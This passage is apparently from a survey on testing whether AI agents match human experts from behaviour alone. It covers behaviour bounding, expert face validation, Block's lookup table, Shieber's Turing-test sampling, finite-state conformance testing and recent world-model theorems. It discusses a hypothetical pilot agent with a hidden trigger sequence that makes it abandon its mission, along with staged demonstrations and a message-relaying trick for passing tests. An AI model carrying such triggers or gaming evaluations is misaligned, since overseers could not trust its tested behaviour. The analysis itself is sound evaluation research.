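Watching the faulty agents run could also have misled an observer. The first could behave in twelve distinct ways and the second in eight, and four of each agent's behaviours contained no errors. If the second agent's eight behaviours were equally likely, it would look correct in half its runs, and an observer who watched three runs would have a one-in-eight chance of seeing no errors.

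With the report, the programmers identified the faults significantly faster (p = .0006) and took less total time to identify and fix them (p = .0002). The report made no significant difference to how long they took to fix a fault once they had identified it (p = .85), which makes sense because they used the same editor either way.

A p-value of .0006 from only five people should be interpreted with some care. Wallace used a paired t-test, which compares the average saving with how much the saving varied between programmers. If the test was two-sided, the average saving must have been more than four times the standard deviation of the savings, so the benefit was large and very consistent. But the test assumes that savings follow a roughly normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. A simpler test based only on whether each person was faster or slower could not have given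 a two-sided p-value below .0625, even if all five were faster. The result for repair time is weaker still, since a study this small could easily fail to detect a modest difference.

The choice of faults limits the result more than the number of programmers does. There were only two faults, each a change to a single rule, and Wallace says they might be considered "best cases" because they were built to show that the method works. For a fault like the one in the seventh family, the report would have shown no difference. The result may also understate the reports' value, since Wallace expects them to save more time on complex agents, where the alternative is to read many long traces, and no one had yet tried to improve how the software displayed them.

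In the study, the software located where the two agents' behaviour differed, and the programmers found the reason by examining the rules. They had internal access to the novice, which an outside observer of an expert or an agent would lack.

### Experts judging by eye

Behaviour bounding was meant to reduce the need for experts to watch agents. Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* describes this practice, *face validation*, as the most common way to validate models of human behaviour. An expert runs the model through a scenario, perhaps giving it orders, and judges whether its visible behaviour is realistic enough for the model's purpose. Goerger warns that good behaviour in the scenarios tried gives limited confidence about even slightly different ones, and recommends examining the model's decision process where its design allows.

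Experts also disagree about what they have seen. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004) had 182 US infantry officers judge simulated soldiers fighting in a village modelled on an Army training site the officers knew. The officers watched two attacks and one defence and rated them on up to 159 questions, using worksheets adapted from those for real soldiers. The researchers found the officers' ratings inconsistent with one another on 50 of the questions.

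The form of the answer made a large difference to the ratings. Some officers could answer only "go" or "no-go", while others used a five- or seven-point scale. The researchers converted all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, with anything below 0.5 a fail. Among officers who had been told the same thing about what they were watching, the go/no-go group rated the soldiers' individual skills at 0.92 on average, and one of the graded-scale groups rated them at 0.48.

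Goerger and colleagues also looked for four kinds of bias, and found at least one in 97 officers, or 53%.

| Bias | Sign of it in the ratings | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | No definite answer to 20% or more of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring | Over 90% of later answers follow the first impression, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation | Overall rating departs from the pattern in the ratings of the parts | 55 (30%) |
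| Contrast | Ratings turn markedly harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

Some of what the four signs count as bias may be sound judgement. One officer in the first group answered only 16 questions, saying the simulation did not provide enough information to assess the rest. An officer whose overall rating is lower than the average of the parts may think that one mistake, such as entering a building without cover, outweighs ten things done well. The researchers suggest letting experts give some items more weight. Still, excluding the officers who showed bias brought the average accuracy score about 49% closer to the researchers' answer key, which suggests that those officers were less reliable judges.

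The researchers told some officers that they were watching a live exercise and others that they were watching a simulation. This had no significant effect on how many showed bias, so the bias does not seem to be a prejudice against computer models and would probably affect assessments of human soldiers too.

People still use this kind of check on newer agents. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), on language models that simulate people, says expert judgement is widely used and warns that fluent, assertive language can lead evaluators to overrate what they read. In some of the 35 studies covered by *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), researchers interviewed their agents and rated how believable the answers were. The review says a proper standard would require comparing the agent with the specific person it is meant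 to represent, and that the data for this are often nearly impossible to get.

Behaviour bounding applies the same comparison to every trace, so a bad first scenario doesn't make later assessments harsher. But it treats a missing radio call the same as a missing formality, so someone still has to decide which of the listed differences matter. Wallace's tests did not include expert judges, and those of Goerger and colleagues did not include automated comparison, so their results can't show which would catch more faults in the same agent.

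Wallace did establish that software can help locate faults in an agent's coded knowledge from traces alone, provided that the agent and the expert share a goal structure, the fault shows in the recordings and the tree can represent it. The corrupted copies shared the expert's goal structure because they inherited their goals from the expert. A pilot and an agent built from interviews with that pilot might also share enough of a structure if they use the same names for their goals. An agent with no explicit goals would leave the goal part of the trace empty, so an investigator would have to work from its inputs and outputs.

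## Lookup tables and finite machines tested from outside

An agent that an investigator can question but not look inside might, in the extreme case, do no reasoning and just look up a stored answer to every question. Philosophers have used this possibility to argue about what good behaviour proves. Computer scientists have studied a simpler kind of machine, for which they can calculate exactly how much testing is enough. In both fields, the conclusion depends on the machine's internal size, and no test from outside can put an upper limit on that size.

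### A stored reply for every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, but others turned it into a definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), makes that definition as strong as possible before trying to refute it. On the strengthened version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that no judge ever makes. ("Intelligence" here means being able to think at all, not being clever.)

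People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every such conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up.

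The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it meets the definition. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of its replies, including any good puns.

The same method would work for actions. An eye that sends the brain pictures made of black and white dots can send only finitely many different pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in an hour. Programmers could in principle list those sequences and attach a movement to each. A simulated pilot using that list would fly as the expert would in every situation, without working anything out.

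### What the table refutes

If such a machine is possible, two systems could behave alike in every actual or possible situation even though only one of them thinks. Thinking therefore can't be a matter of behaviour alone. Block rules out the lookup table because its processing is so simple, but he accepts that a thinking machine could work differently from people. If Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, and psychologists then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours, it would be prejudice to deny that they think.

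Behaviour can still be evidence. Block accepts that we normally judge a system's intelligence by what it can do, but adds that this evidence can mislead. In one of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Anyone who sees only one board will take Jones for a genius. Similarly, an AI agent can give a good diagnosis by copying it from the referral letter.

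*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the judgement that the machine lacks intelligence should rest on its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Block had considered that the conversation itself might give the machine away, since a table finished last year contains nothing about this week's news. But an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either, so the programmers could imitate a castaway.

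### How large the table would have to be

Block also calculates how much the machine would have to store. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. A smaller version of the machine stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say, arranged as a branching tree. Only the judge's 50 sentences then vary, so the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, still far too many to store.

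Block replies that a definition of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it. Anyone who adds "provided the machine is not too big" has put a condition on what is inside the machine, which concedes Block's point.

An investigator testing a real agent can rule out any lookup table too large to fit in the universe. The computer scientist Hector Levesque works this out for addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). Levesque is arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. In Levesque's version, people pass lists of twenty ten-digit numbers into the room, and a person inside who can't add passes back the totals.

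In one version, the person uses Book A, which contains the total for every possible list. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on until the twentieth gives the total. Someone who looks up totals like this isn't adding. But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. A partial book would not help, because even if it held 10²⁰ totals, about the most that anyone could store when Levesque wrote, a randomly chosen list would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of being in it.

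Book B is about as long as a pamphlet and contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums, with instructions for adding the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even without realising that the symbols were numbers. If the room gives correct totals for random lists, it must contain some procedure that takes the numbers apart and combines partial results. Levesque doesn't prove this, but argues that no alternative is plausible once a table is too large.

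The argument has no force for small tasks, and some tasks that experts do are small once someone has reduced them to a form.

| Task | Possible inputs | Would a full table fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a drug from 20 yes/no findings | 2²⁰, about 1 million | Yes, on a phone |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | Barely, by Levesque's estimate |
| Choose a drug from 400 yes/no findings | 2⁴⁰⁰, about 10¹²⁰ | No |
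| Add twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ | No |
| Converse for an hour (tree version) | About 10⁷⁵⁰ | No |

An agent that matched a physician on every possible combination of 20 findings could simply be a lookup table. With 400 findings, there would be too many combinations to store in a table, but the agent might still use only three of the findings.

### From a sample of answers to a general ability

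A judge can try only some of the possible conversations, so the size argument needs a way to generalise from those to the rest. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) borrows one from computer science. An interactive proof convinces a questioner through repeated random challenges, with only a small, known chance of error.

Suppose a judge draws k test conversations at random from all possible ones, and the agent replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. The agent might have been lucky, and might really be able to handle fewer than half of all conversations. Shieber shows that in that case the chance of such a good score is less than

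e^(−k/16)

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The formula overestimates it. An agent that could handle exactly half of all conversations would score 75 or more out of 100 only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

Shieber then asks how much an agent would have to store to handle that many conversations from memory. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Shieber takes 10²⁰⁰ bits as a generous upper limit on what the universe could store. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is more than 10²⁰⁰, a table covering texts of about 670 characters would exceed that limit. That is about 140 words, which a person can say in under a minute. Work on quantum gravity suggests a lower limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would reduce the 140 words to about 80. Even if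 the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table covering texts of about 800 words would not fit.

An agent that does well in many unpredictable conversations of a few minutes each is therefore almost certainly not reading from a table. Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and claims only that the test can still be strong evidence despite Block's argument.

The numbers hold only if the agent can't foresee the questions. A developer who knows which questions the agent handles well can stage a demonstration whose transcript looks just like that of a passed test. The agent also has to work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves.

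The standard for passing matters too. Block points out that most people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a fairly small tree and some conversational tricks. It would have less room for such tricks if it were tested on a physician's choice of drug instead of small talk.

### A general procedure, but whose?

Ruling out the table removes only one rival explanation from the Bayes' rule calculation. Any compact procedure that gets the same answers in another way is still a rival, and Levesque describes several. With Book C, the person has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and uses it to add the numbers on the list one at a time. Levesque counts this as addition, done in base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10.

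Multiplication is a real example. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. A method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962 takes about n^1.58 steps. Both always give the correct product, and Levesque accepts both as multiplication. An investigator couldn't tell from the answers whether an agent uses the same method as the expert, but might get some evidence from the timing, because doubling the number of digits makes the school method take about four times as long and Karatsuba and Ofman's about three times.

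Some compact machines are hard to classify. Block imagines a robot whose computer deduces what a person would say from a complete description of that person's psychological mechanisms. Its storage need not grow with the length of the conversation, so a size limit doesn't exclude it. Block doubted that deducing someone's thoughts amounts to thinking them, but later told Shieber that this claim was too strong. If the person were a physician, the robot would choose each treatment by calculating how the physician would reason.

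Neither argument rules out rare exceptions. Shieber's sampling shows that an agent can handle at least a chosen share of possible conversations. An agent could comfortably exceed that share and still behave quite differently in a few situations, and a rule for one such situation takes almost no storage.

### Why no finite test settles it

Suppose a simulated pilot does exactly what the expert would do until it hears six particular radio calls in a row, and then abandons the mission and flies home. If there are 20 possible calls, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, different sequences of six. A tester who tried 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1 in 64,000 chance of finding the one that makes the pilot fly home.

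Buller's computer, which seemed to return whatever number it received, also had an exception at input 6. But earlier inputs did not affect its response, so a tester could try every input if there were a limited number of them. The pilot's response depends on the calls it has heard before, and a series of calls can be any length, so the trigger could be longer than any series the tester has tried.

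Edward Moore showed in 1956 that this problem is unavoidable. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment and behave differently in another. Moore was writing about *finite-state machines*, which have a limited number of internal states. The current state holds everything about past inputs that can affect what the machine does next. When the machine receives input x in state s, it gives an output λ(s, x) and moves to a new state δ(s, x). Block's tree is a finite-state machine with a state for each point the conversation might reach.

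Engineers who build communication systems face a practical version of Moore's problem, called *conformance testing*. They have a machine's complete design and a finished product whose inside they can't see, and they want to know whether the product behaves as designed. Lee and Yannakakis survey the field in *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (1996) and give a shorter account in *Conformance Testing*. They explain that the task is impossible without a limit on the number of states in the product, because a faulty part could always lie just beyond the point where the test ended. The product also must not change during testing. Under these assumptions, a finite test can be conclusive.

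### A complete test of a three-state box

One example is a small machine from Lee and Yannakakis, which can be pictured as a box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp that flashes or stays dark after each press. A third button resets the box to state 1 from any state.

| State | Press a | Press b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark, stays in 1 | Flash, moves to 2 |
| 2 | Flash, stays in 2 | Flash, moves to 3 |
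| 3 | Dark, stays in 3 | Dark, moves to 1 |

The tester can see only the lamp, but each state has its own pattern of responses to buttons a and b. State 1 flashes only for b, state 2 flashes for both, and state 3 stays dark for both. A tester who finds all three patterns knows that the box has at least three states. If it can't have more than three, each pattern identifies a single state.

The tester still has to check where each press leads. For example, pressing a in state 3 should leave the box in state 3. To check this, the tester resets the box, presses b twice to reach state 3, presses a, and presses a again to see the response. After another reset, the tester repeats the steps but finishes with b. The lamp should stay dark on the final press both times.

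Checking every button in every state this way takes eight sequences, each starting from a reset: aa, ab, baa, bab, bbaa, bbab, bbba and bbbb. Any box with three states or fewer that gives the right signals on these 26 presses will give the right signals on every sequence, however long.

Suppose that a faulty box has a fourth state. Pressing a in state 1 moves it to state 4, which responds to a single press of either button as state 1 does. But pressing b in state 4 leads to state 3 instead of state 2. This box passes all eight sequences. The sequence aba would reveal the fault, because the correct box gives dark, flash, flash and the faulty one gives dark, flash, dark. The original test was complete only for boxes with at most three states.

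### The price of each extra state

To allow for one extra state, a tester can insert each possible button press between arriving at a state and checking it. This turns the eight sequences into sixteen, one of which begins with aba. Each further state doubles the number again, so allowing for ten extra states takes 8,192 sequences. With 20 buttons instead of two, each extra state would multiply the number by 20.

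No method could avoid this kind of growth. The simplest design is a box with one state whose lamp never flashes. A faulty version with k extra states can work like a combination lock. Each correct press moves it on by one state, any wrong press sends it back to the start, and the last press of the code makes the lamp flash. If the box has p buttons, there are p^(k+1) possible codes, and a test has to include all of them to rule out every such fault. With 20 buttons and five extra states, that makes 64 million codes.

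Even without extra states, large machines are hard to test. The Soviet researcher M. P. Vasilevskii showed in 1973 that the length of a complete test need only grow in proportion to pn³, where p is the number of inputs and n is the number of states, and that some machines need tests that long. In 1978, T. S. Chow gave a practical way to construct such tests for machines with a reliable reset. For a machine with 100,000 states and 20 inputs, pn³ is 2 × 10¹⁶, and applying that many inputs at a million a second would take over 600 years.

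Lee and Yannakakis report that communication systems with hundreds of thousands of states are typical, so engineers usually settle for making the machine perform each step in its design at least once. On the three-state box, the sequence ababab does this in six presses. It would miss a box that stayed in state 3 after the last press instead of returning to state 1. If the box also reliably displayed its current state, the same six presses would be a complete test. In this example, that small amount of internal access replaces most of the testing.

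The limit on the number of states has to come from outside the test, such as from the design or the amount of memory. Memory gives a very loose limit, because each added bit can double the number of states, and 40 bits already allow about a trillion. Shieber's ceiling of 10¹²⁰ bits is too loose for the same reason. It rules out a table of conversations but allows 2 to the power 10¹²⁰ states.

When the standard is a human expert, the investigator also lacks the design. No one has a table of a physician's states, and a physician can't be reset between cases. The investigator would have to infer the correct behaviour from a finite record of what the physician did, and Moore's result applies to that record as well. Conformance testing could show that an agent follows a written treatment protocol, if the protocol were small enough, but not that the agent agrees with the physician who wrote it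 about cases the protocol doesn't cover.

### Equivalent machines built differently

A complete test does show which differences between past inputs a machine has to keep track of internally, because it identifies the smallest machine that behaves the same way. Lee and Yannakakis explain that merging all the states that behave identically produces this machine, which is unique apart from the names of its states. The three-state box, for instance, must somehow record the number of presses of b since the reset, ignoring complete rounds of three.

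How the box does this remains open. One box might store a number, add 1 at each press of b, and go back to 1 after 3. Another might look up its next state in a table with six entries, one for each button in each state. Their lamps would agree on every sequence of presses, but the boxes might take different times to respond, and damage would affect them differently. Damage to one table entry would cause errors only after one button press in one state, while damage to the adding mechanism could affect every press of b. Researchers have also found trained neural networks that behave alike but compute differently.

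## What an agent's choices prove about its model of the world

Conformance testing is conclusive only if the tester can put a limit on the machine's size. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead started by assuming that the agent is good at what it does. In 2025 they published two results that seem to conflict. One proves that a competent agent's choices reveal how its surroundings work, and the other that an agent's choices in one setting often don't determine what it will choose in another.

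Both results concern the agent's *world model*, the information inside the agent that predicts the results of its actions. In the ward example, only the physician has one. If choices alone could reveal a world model, investigators could compare an agent's knowledge with an expert's without looking inside either.

### Reading a probability from a first move

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose *policy* maps a situation and a goal to an action. A goal can be a chain of steps, and the number of steps is its *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot usually makes good decisions, its choice is evidence about how likely the repair is to work.

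The proof turns this idea into a measuring procedure. Suppose a simulated pilot's engine has stopped, and pressing the restart button works 30% of the time. The investigators give the pilot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then succeed in at most k of ten restart attempts, or turn right first and then succeed in more than k. The pilot has unlimited time and can shut the engine down again after each success. The investigators record only the first turn.

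| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent turns right while k is 2 or less and switches to left at 3. The investigators divide 3 by the ten attempts to get 0.3, without ever watching a restart. They can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to get all the *transition probabilities*, the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

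The theorem also covers agents that make mistakes. An agent with failure rate δ has, on every goal, at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of success. With δ = 0.5, the pilot may pick the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could turn left at k = 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, or still turn right at k = 3. It must still choose correctly at k = 1 and k = 4. The switch must therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate must lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

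Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent learned or whether its preferences are consistent. They do assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the current state in full and must not choose at random. Medicine violates several of these conditions. A patient who dies can't return to an earlier state, and no one can treat the same infection 25 times from the same starting point.

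### How accurate the recovered model is

For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching the right state and acting, and one for the outcome. The first turn adds one more step, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. If P is 0.5 and n is 51, the formula gives √(0.5/50), or 0.10, for a perfect agent and √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, for an agent with δ = 0.5.

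Halving the agent's success rate raises the error so little because the number of successes in a long run of attempts usually stays close to its average. As k moves away from that average, one option soon becomes far more likely than the other, and even a careless agent has to choose it. For any failure rate below 1, investigators can make the error as small as they like by using long enough goals.

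The bound is less informative for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the bound allows an error of 2 percentage points even for a perfect agent at depth 51, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 3%. An agent could therefore do very well by this standard and still contain almost no information about how often an engine catches fire.

If a human pilot and an agent both met the standard perfectly at depth 51, the value recovered from each one's choices for a 50% event would be within 0.10 of the truth, so the two values would be within 0.20 of each other. This is an unusually strong inference from good performance to shared knowledge, and it holds even if the two take different actions, as long as both succeed at the same wide range of goals.

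### Why single choices reveal so little

In the ward example, the physician and the agent each made one choice per patient, always with the same aim. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices put no limit on any transition probability, even if it chooses perfectly for every possible one-step goal.

Suppose an agent's goal is recovery by the next day, and it gives drug A instead of drug B. That choice fits recovery rates of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 20% and 10%, or equal rates of any size. It shows that A is at least as likely to work as B according to the agent's model, but not how likely either is to work. An agent could pick the better drug for every patient and contain no information about how often either works. The restart goals avoid this problem by making the agent weigh successes against failures over many attempts, so the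 point where it switches indicates how high the recovery rates are in its model.

Even a very long record of matching prescriptions is therefore weak evidence that an agent shares a physician's expectations, because more patients only add more choices of the same kind. Investigators would learn more by giving the agent goals it doesn't normally have.

### Recovering a model that was there

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned about the environment from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers used a simpler set of goals than in the proof, with a weaker guarantee.

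The recovered probabilities were off by an average of 0.171 for the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, and by 0.031 for the most experienced agents and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's bound useless. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

These agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the questions can extract a model that is already there, not that agents built without one acquire it. The extracted model seems to include the agents' mistakes too. For the least experienced agents, even the longest goals only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155. With 100 combinations of state and action, 500 steps allow about five tries of each, and an estimate of a 20% chance from five tries is off by 0.13 on average. Most of the remaining error therefore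 probably came from what the agents had learned.

### Information in the policy, and its use

The theorem proves that a competent agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show how the agent uses this information, for instance whether it uses it to plan, and that it doesn't support any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Block's lookup table helps to show how little the theorem implies about reasoning. Such a table could list the right first turn for every either-or goal about restarts. Anyone could work out the 30% from its entries, so by this definition the table contains a world model, though it does no planning. Someone could derive the same transition probabilities from a physician who thinks through the course of an infection as from a table of good responses. Matching world models are evidence of shared underlying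 knowledge, in the thin sense of shared information, but they don't establish strong equivalence.

The procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans so badly that its choices don't reflect what it knows. Richens and colleagues note that researchers with access to the agent's internal states might still find the model there.

### The agent's own model

The main theorem recovers facts about the environment, because only an agent that is right about the environment can be competent at so many goals. Someone comparing an agent with an expert also wants to know where each of them is wrong. Suppose a physician thinks a drug works for 70% of patients when it works for 50%. If the agent's choices also fit 70%, that is better evidence of a common source than if both had the true figure, which anyone could have learned independently from enough cases. But the theorem may not apply to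 either of them, because the mistake may make them less competent than it requires.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant for this situation, which requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible *according to its own world model*, which may be mistaken. The questions and the bound stay the same, but the procedure now returns the agent's own model. A comparison with an expert needs this version. To use it, investigators have to assume that the agent has a world model and acts on it fairly consistently. The main theorem does not assume a world model, because its proof derives one from the agent's competence.

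Building a full model with the variant could take more questions than a physician can answer, though a program can answer them in a simulation. An environment with 20 states and five actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 attempts per goal, finding each switching point takes about five questions if every question halves the remaining range, so a full model could take 10,000 questions.

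Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found a cheaper way to estimate people's beliefs. They watch someone perform tasks whose goals are known and look for the beliefs about cause and effect that would make the person's actions sensible. A player who keeps overshooting a target, for example, may be underestimating inertia. The method assumes that the chance of choosing an action a depends on its value Q(a), which is how good the action would be if the person's beliefs were true:

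P(a) = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all available actions)

An action whose value is 2 higher than another's is then about seven times as likely to be chosen. Mistakes that the agent's beliefs don't explain count as noise.

One task isn't enough for this method either. If the player only ever flies to one landing pad, the actions fit the belief that every button leads straight to that pad. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the player's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could produce. In a study where 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, the recovered beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers then used those beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go and to help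 the player get there.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two assumptions of the first theorem. The agent can choose partly at random, and it doesn't have to see the full state of its environment.

Allowing random choices weakens the result. An agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so its failure rate is at most 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing. The new theorem therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and its bound is looser. With P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the probability recovered from a perfect agent may be off by 0.18, compared with 0.10 under the earlier theorem. Investigators also have to repeat each question to see which option the agent favours.

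The result for hidden states is closer to medical practice, where a physician sees test results and not the infection itself, but it seems to demand very little understanding because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that with unlimited time an agent can act at random and will eventually make all the attempts that the goal requires. Only its first decision matters. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, such as a clear test result, an agent might achieve them without any information about the hidden states. The result might also fail under a time limit, which most medical decisions have.

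Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For instance, the agent can choose between one successful restart and m failures in a row. If the chance of success is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24, so a perfect agent will prefer the failures at m = 3 and the success at m = 4. Those two choices alone place the chance that a restart succeeds between 0.28 and 0.32. A person could answer questions like these, but saying which bet they would take is closer to testimony than to behaviour.

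### Two causal models with the same records

All of this concerns a single, unchanging environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an agent's behaviour in one environment predicts its choices after that environment changes.

The main example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

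The example has five equally common types of patient, who differ in unmeasured ways, such as fitness. The table shows whether each type recovers on A and on B. Two causal models produce the recorded results but predict different outcomes once the second drug has fixed everyone's blood pressure.

| Type | Usual blood pressure | Recorded (A / B) | Fixed, model 1 (A / B) | Fixed, model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
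| 1 | Good | No / Yes | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No / Yes | No / No | Yes / No |
| 3 | Poor | Yes / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| 4 | Good | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No / No | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models agree with the records about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good. They differ on types 2, 3 and 5, because no one has seen those patients with good blood pressure. In model 1, treatment A never works for them and B works for two of the three. In model 2, A works for all three and B for none.

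In the original setting, an agent with either model prefers B because the recovery rate is 0.6 with B and 0.4 with A. With everyone's blood pressure fixed, an agent with model 1 still prefers B, but an agent with model 2 switches to A. If a physician had one of these models and the AI system had the other, they could agree on every patient for years and then disagree about every patient taking the second drug. Those patients are a discriminating case because the choices made for them reveal a difference between the models that no amount of data from the original setting could reveal.

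Among the patients who had good blood pressure anyway, treatment B worked for all and A for half. This may not mean B is better for the other patients, because those with good blood pressure may have been fitter to begin with, and giving the others the same blood pressure doesn't make them as fit.

### When the records can rule out a treatment

Sometimes the records do settle the matter. Bellot and colleagues call a decision ruled out if some alternative beats it in every causal model that fits the records. To check this in the medical example, an observer can imagine the worst case for treatment B, in which every patient with changed blood pressure recovers on A and none recovers on B. If B still comes out ahead, the agent won't choose A. When neither treatment affects blood pressure, the condition is

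P(good blood pressure and recovery on B) − P(good blood pressure and recovery on A) > P(poor blood pressure)

The left-hand side is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2, while 0.6 of the patients have poor blood pressure. B could therefore end up 0.4 behind A, as it does in model 2. Reversing the treatments shows that A could end up 0.8 behind B, so the records rule out neither result.

Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients have good blood pressure even without the change, and that 70 of those 90 recover on B but only 45 on A. B's lead of 25 patients is larger than the number whose blood pressure would change, which is ten, so A cannot be the better treatment after the change. A physician and an agent that had both learned from these records, and both wanted patients to recover, would then have to choose B even if they reasoned differently, so their agreement would not show whether they reasoned alike.

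The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each decision in a given setting, which Bellot and colleagues call being *grounded* in that setting. It also assumes that the agent chooses whichever decision is best according to its model, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. To learn the effects of both treatments from the records, the observer also needs an agent that sometimes tries each of them, because an agent that always gave B would leave no data about A.

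The next table shows how far each treatment could fall behind as these assumptions weaken. A value above zero would rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer assumes | B's worst result against A | A's worst result against B |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues its own measure of health, which is positive in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
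| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the agent learns that something about blood pressure will be different in the new setting, but the observer doesn't know how the agent interprets this. Bellot and colleagues prove that in such a case the records can't rule anything out, whatever they contain. This situation is common. When a hospital moves an agent to a new site, its staff may expect the patients to differ but not know how.

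Records from several settings can narrow the range, as can outside knowledge about what causes what. For instance, if a new hospital will fix both blood pressure and weight, records from a place that fixed only one of them can help.

Even in the original setting, investigators can't infer some of an agent's beliefs from its choices. Under one definition of fairness, an agent's model is fair if it implies that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. If 60% of a group recover on a treatment, the records are compatible with a model that gives the same people any recovery rate from 0% to 100% had they belonged to the other group. Investigators therefore can't tell from such records whether the agent's model is fair by this definition.

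### When the goal is unknown too

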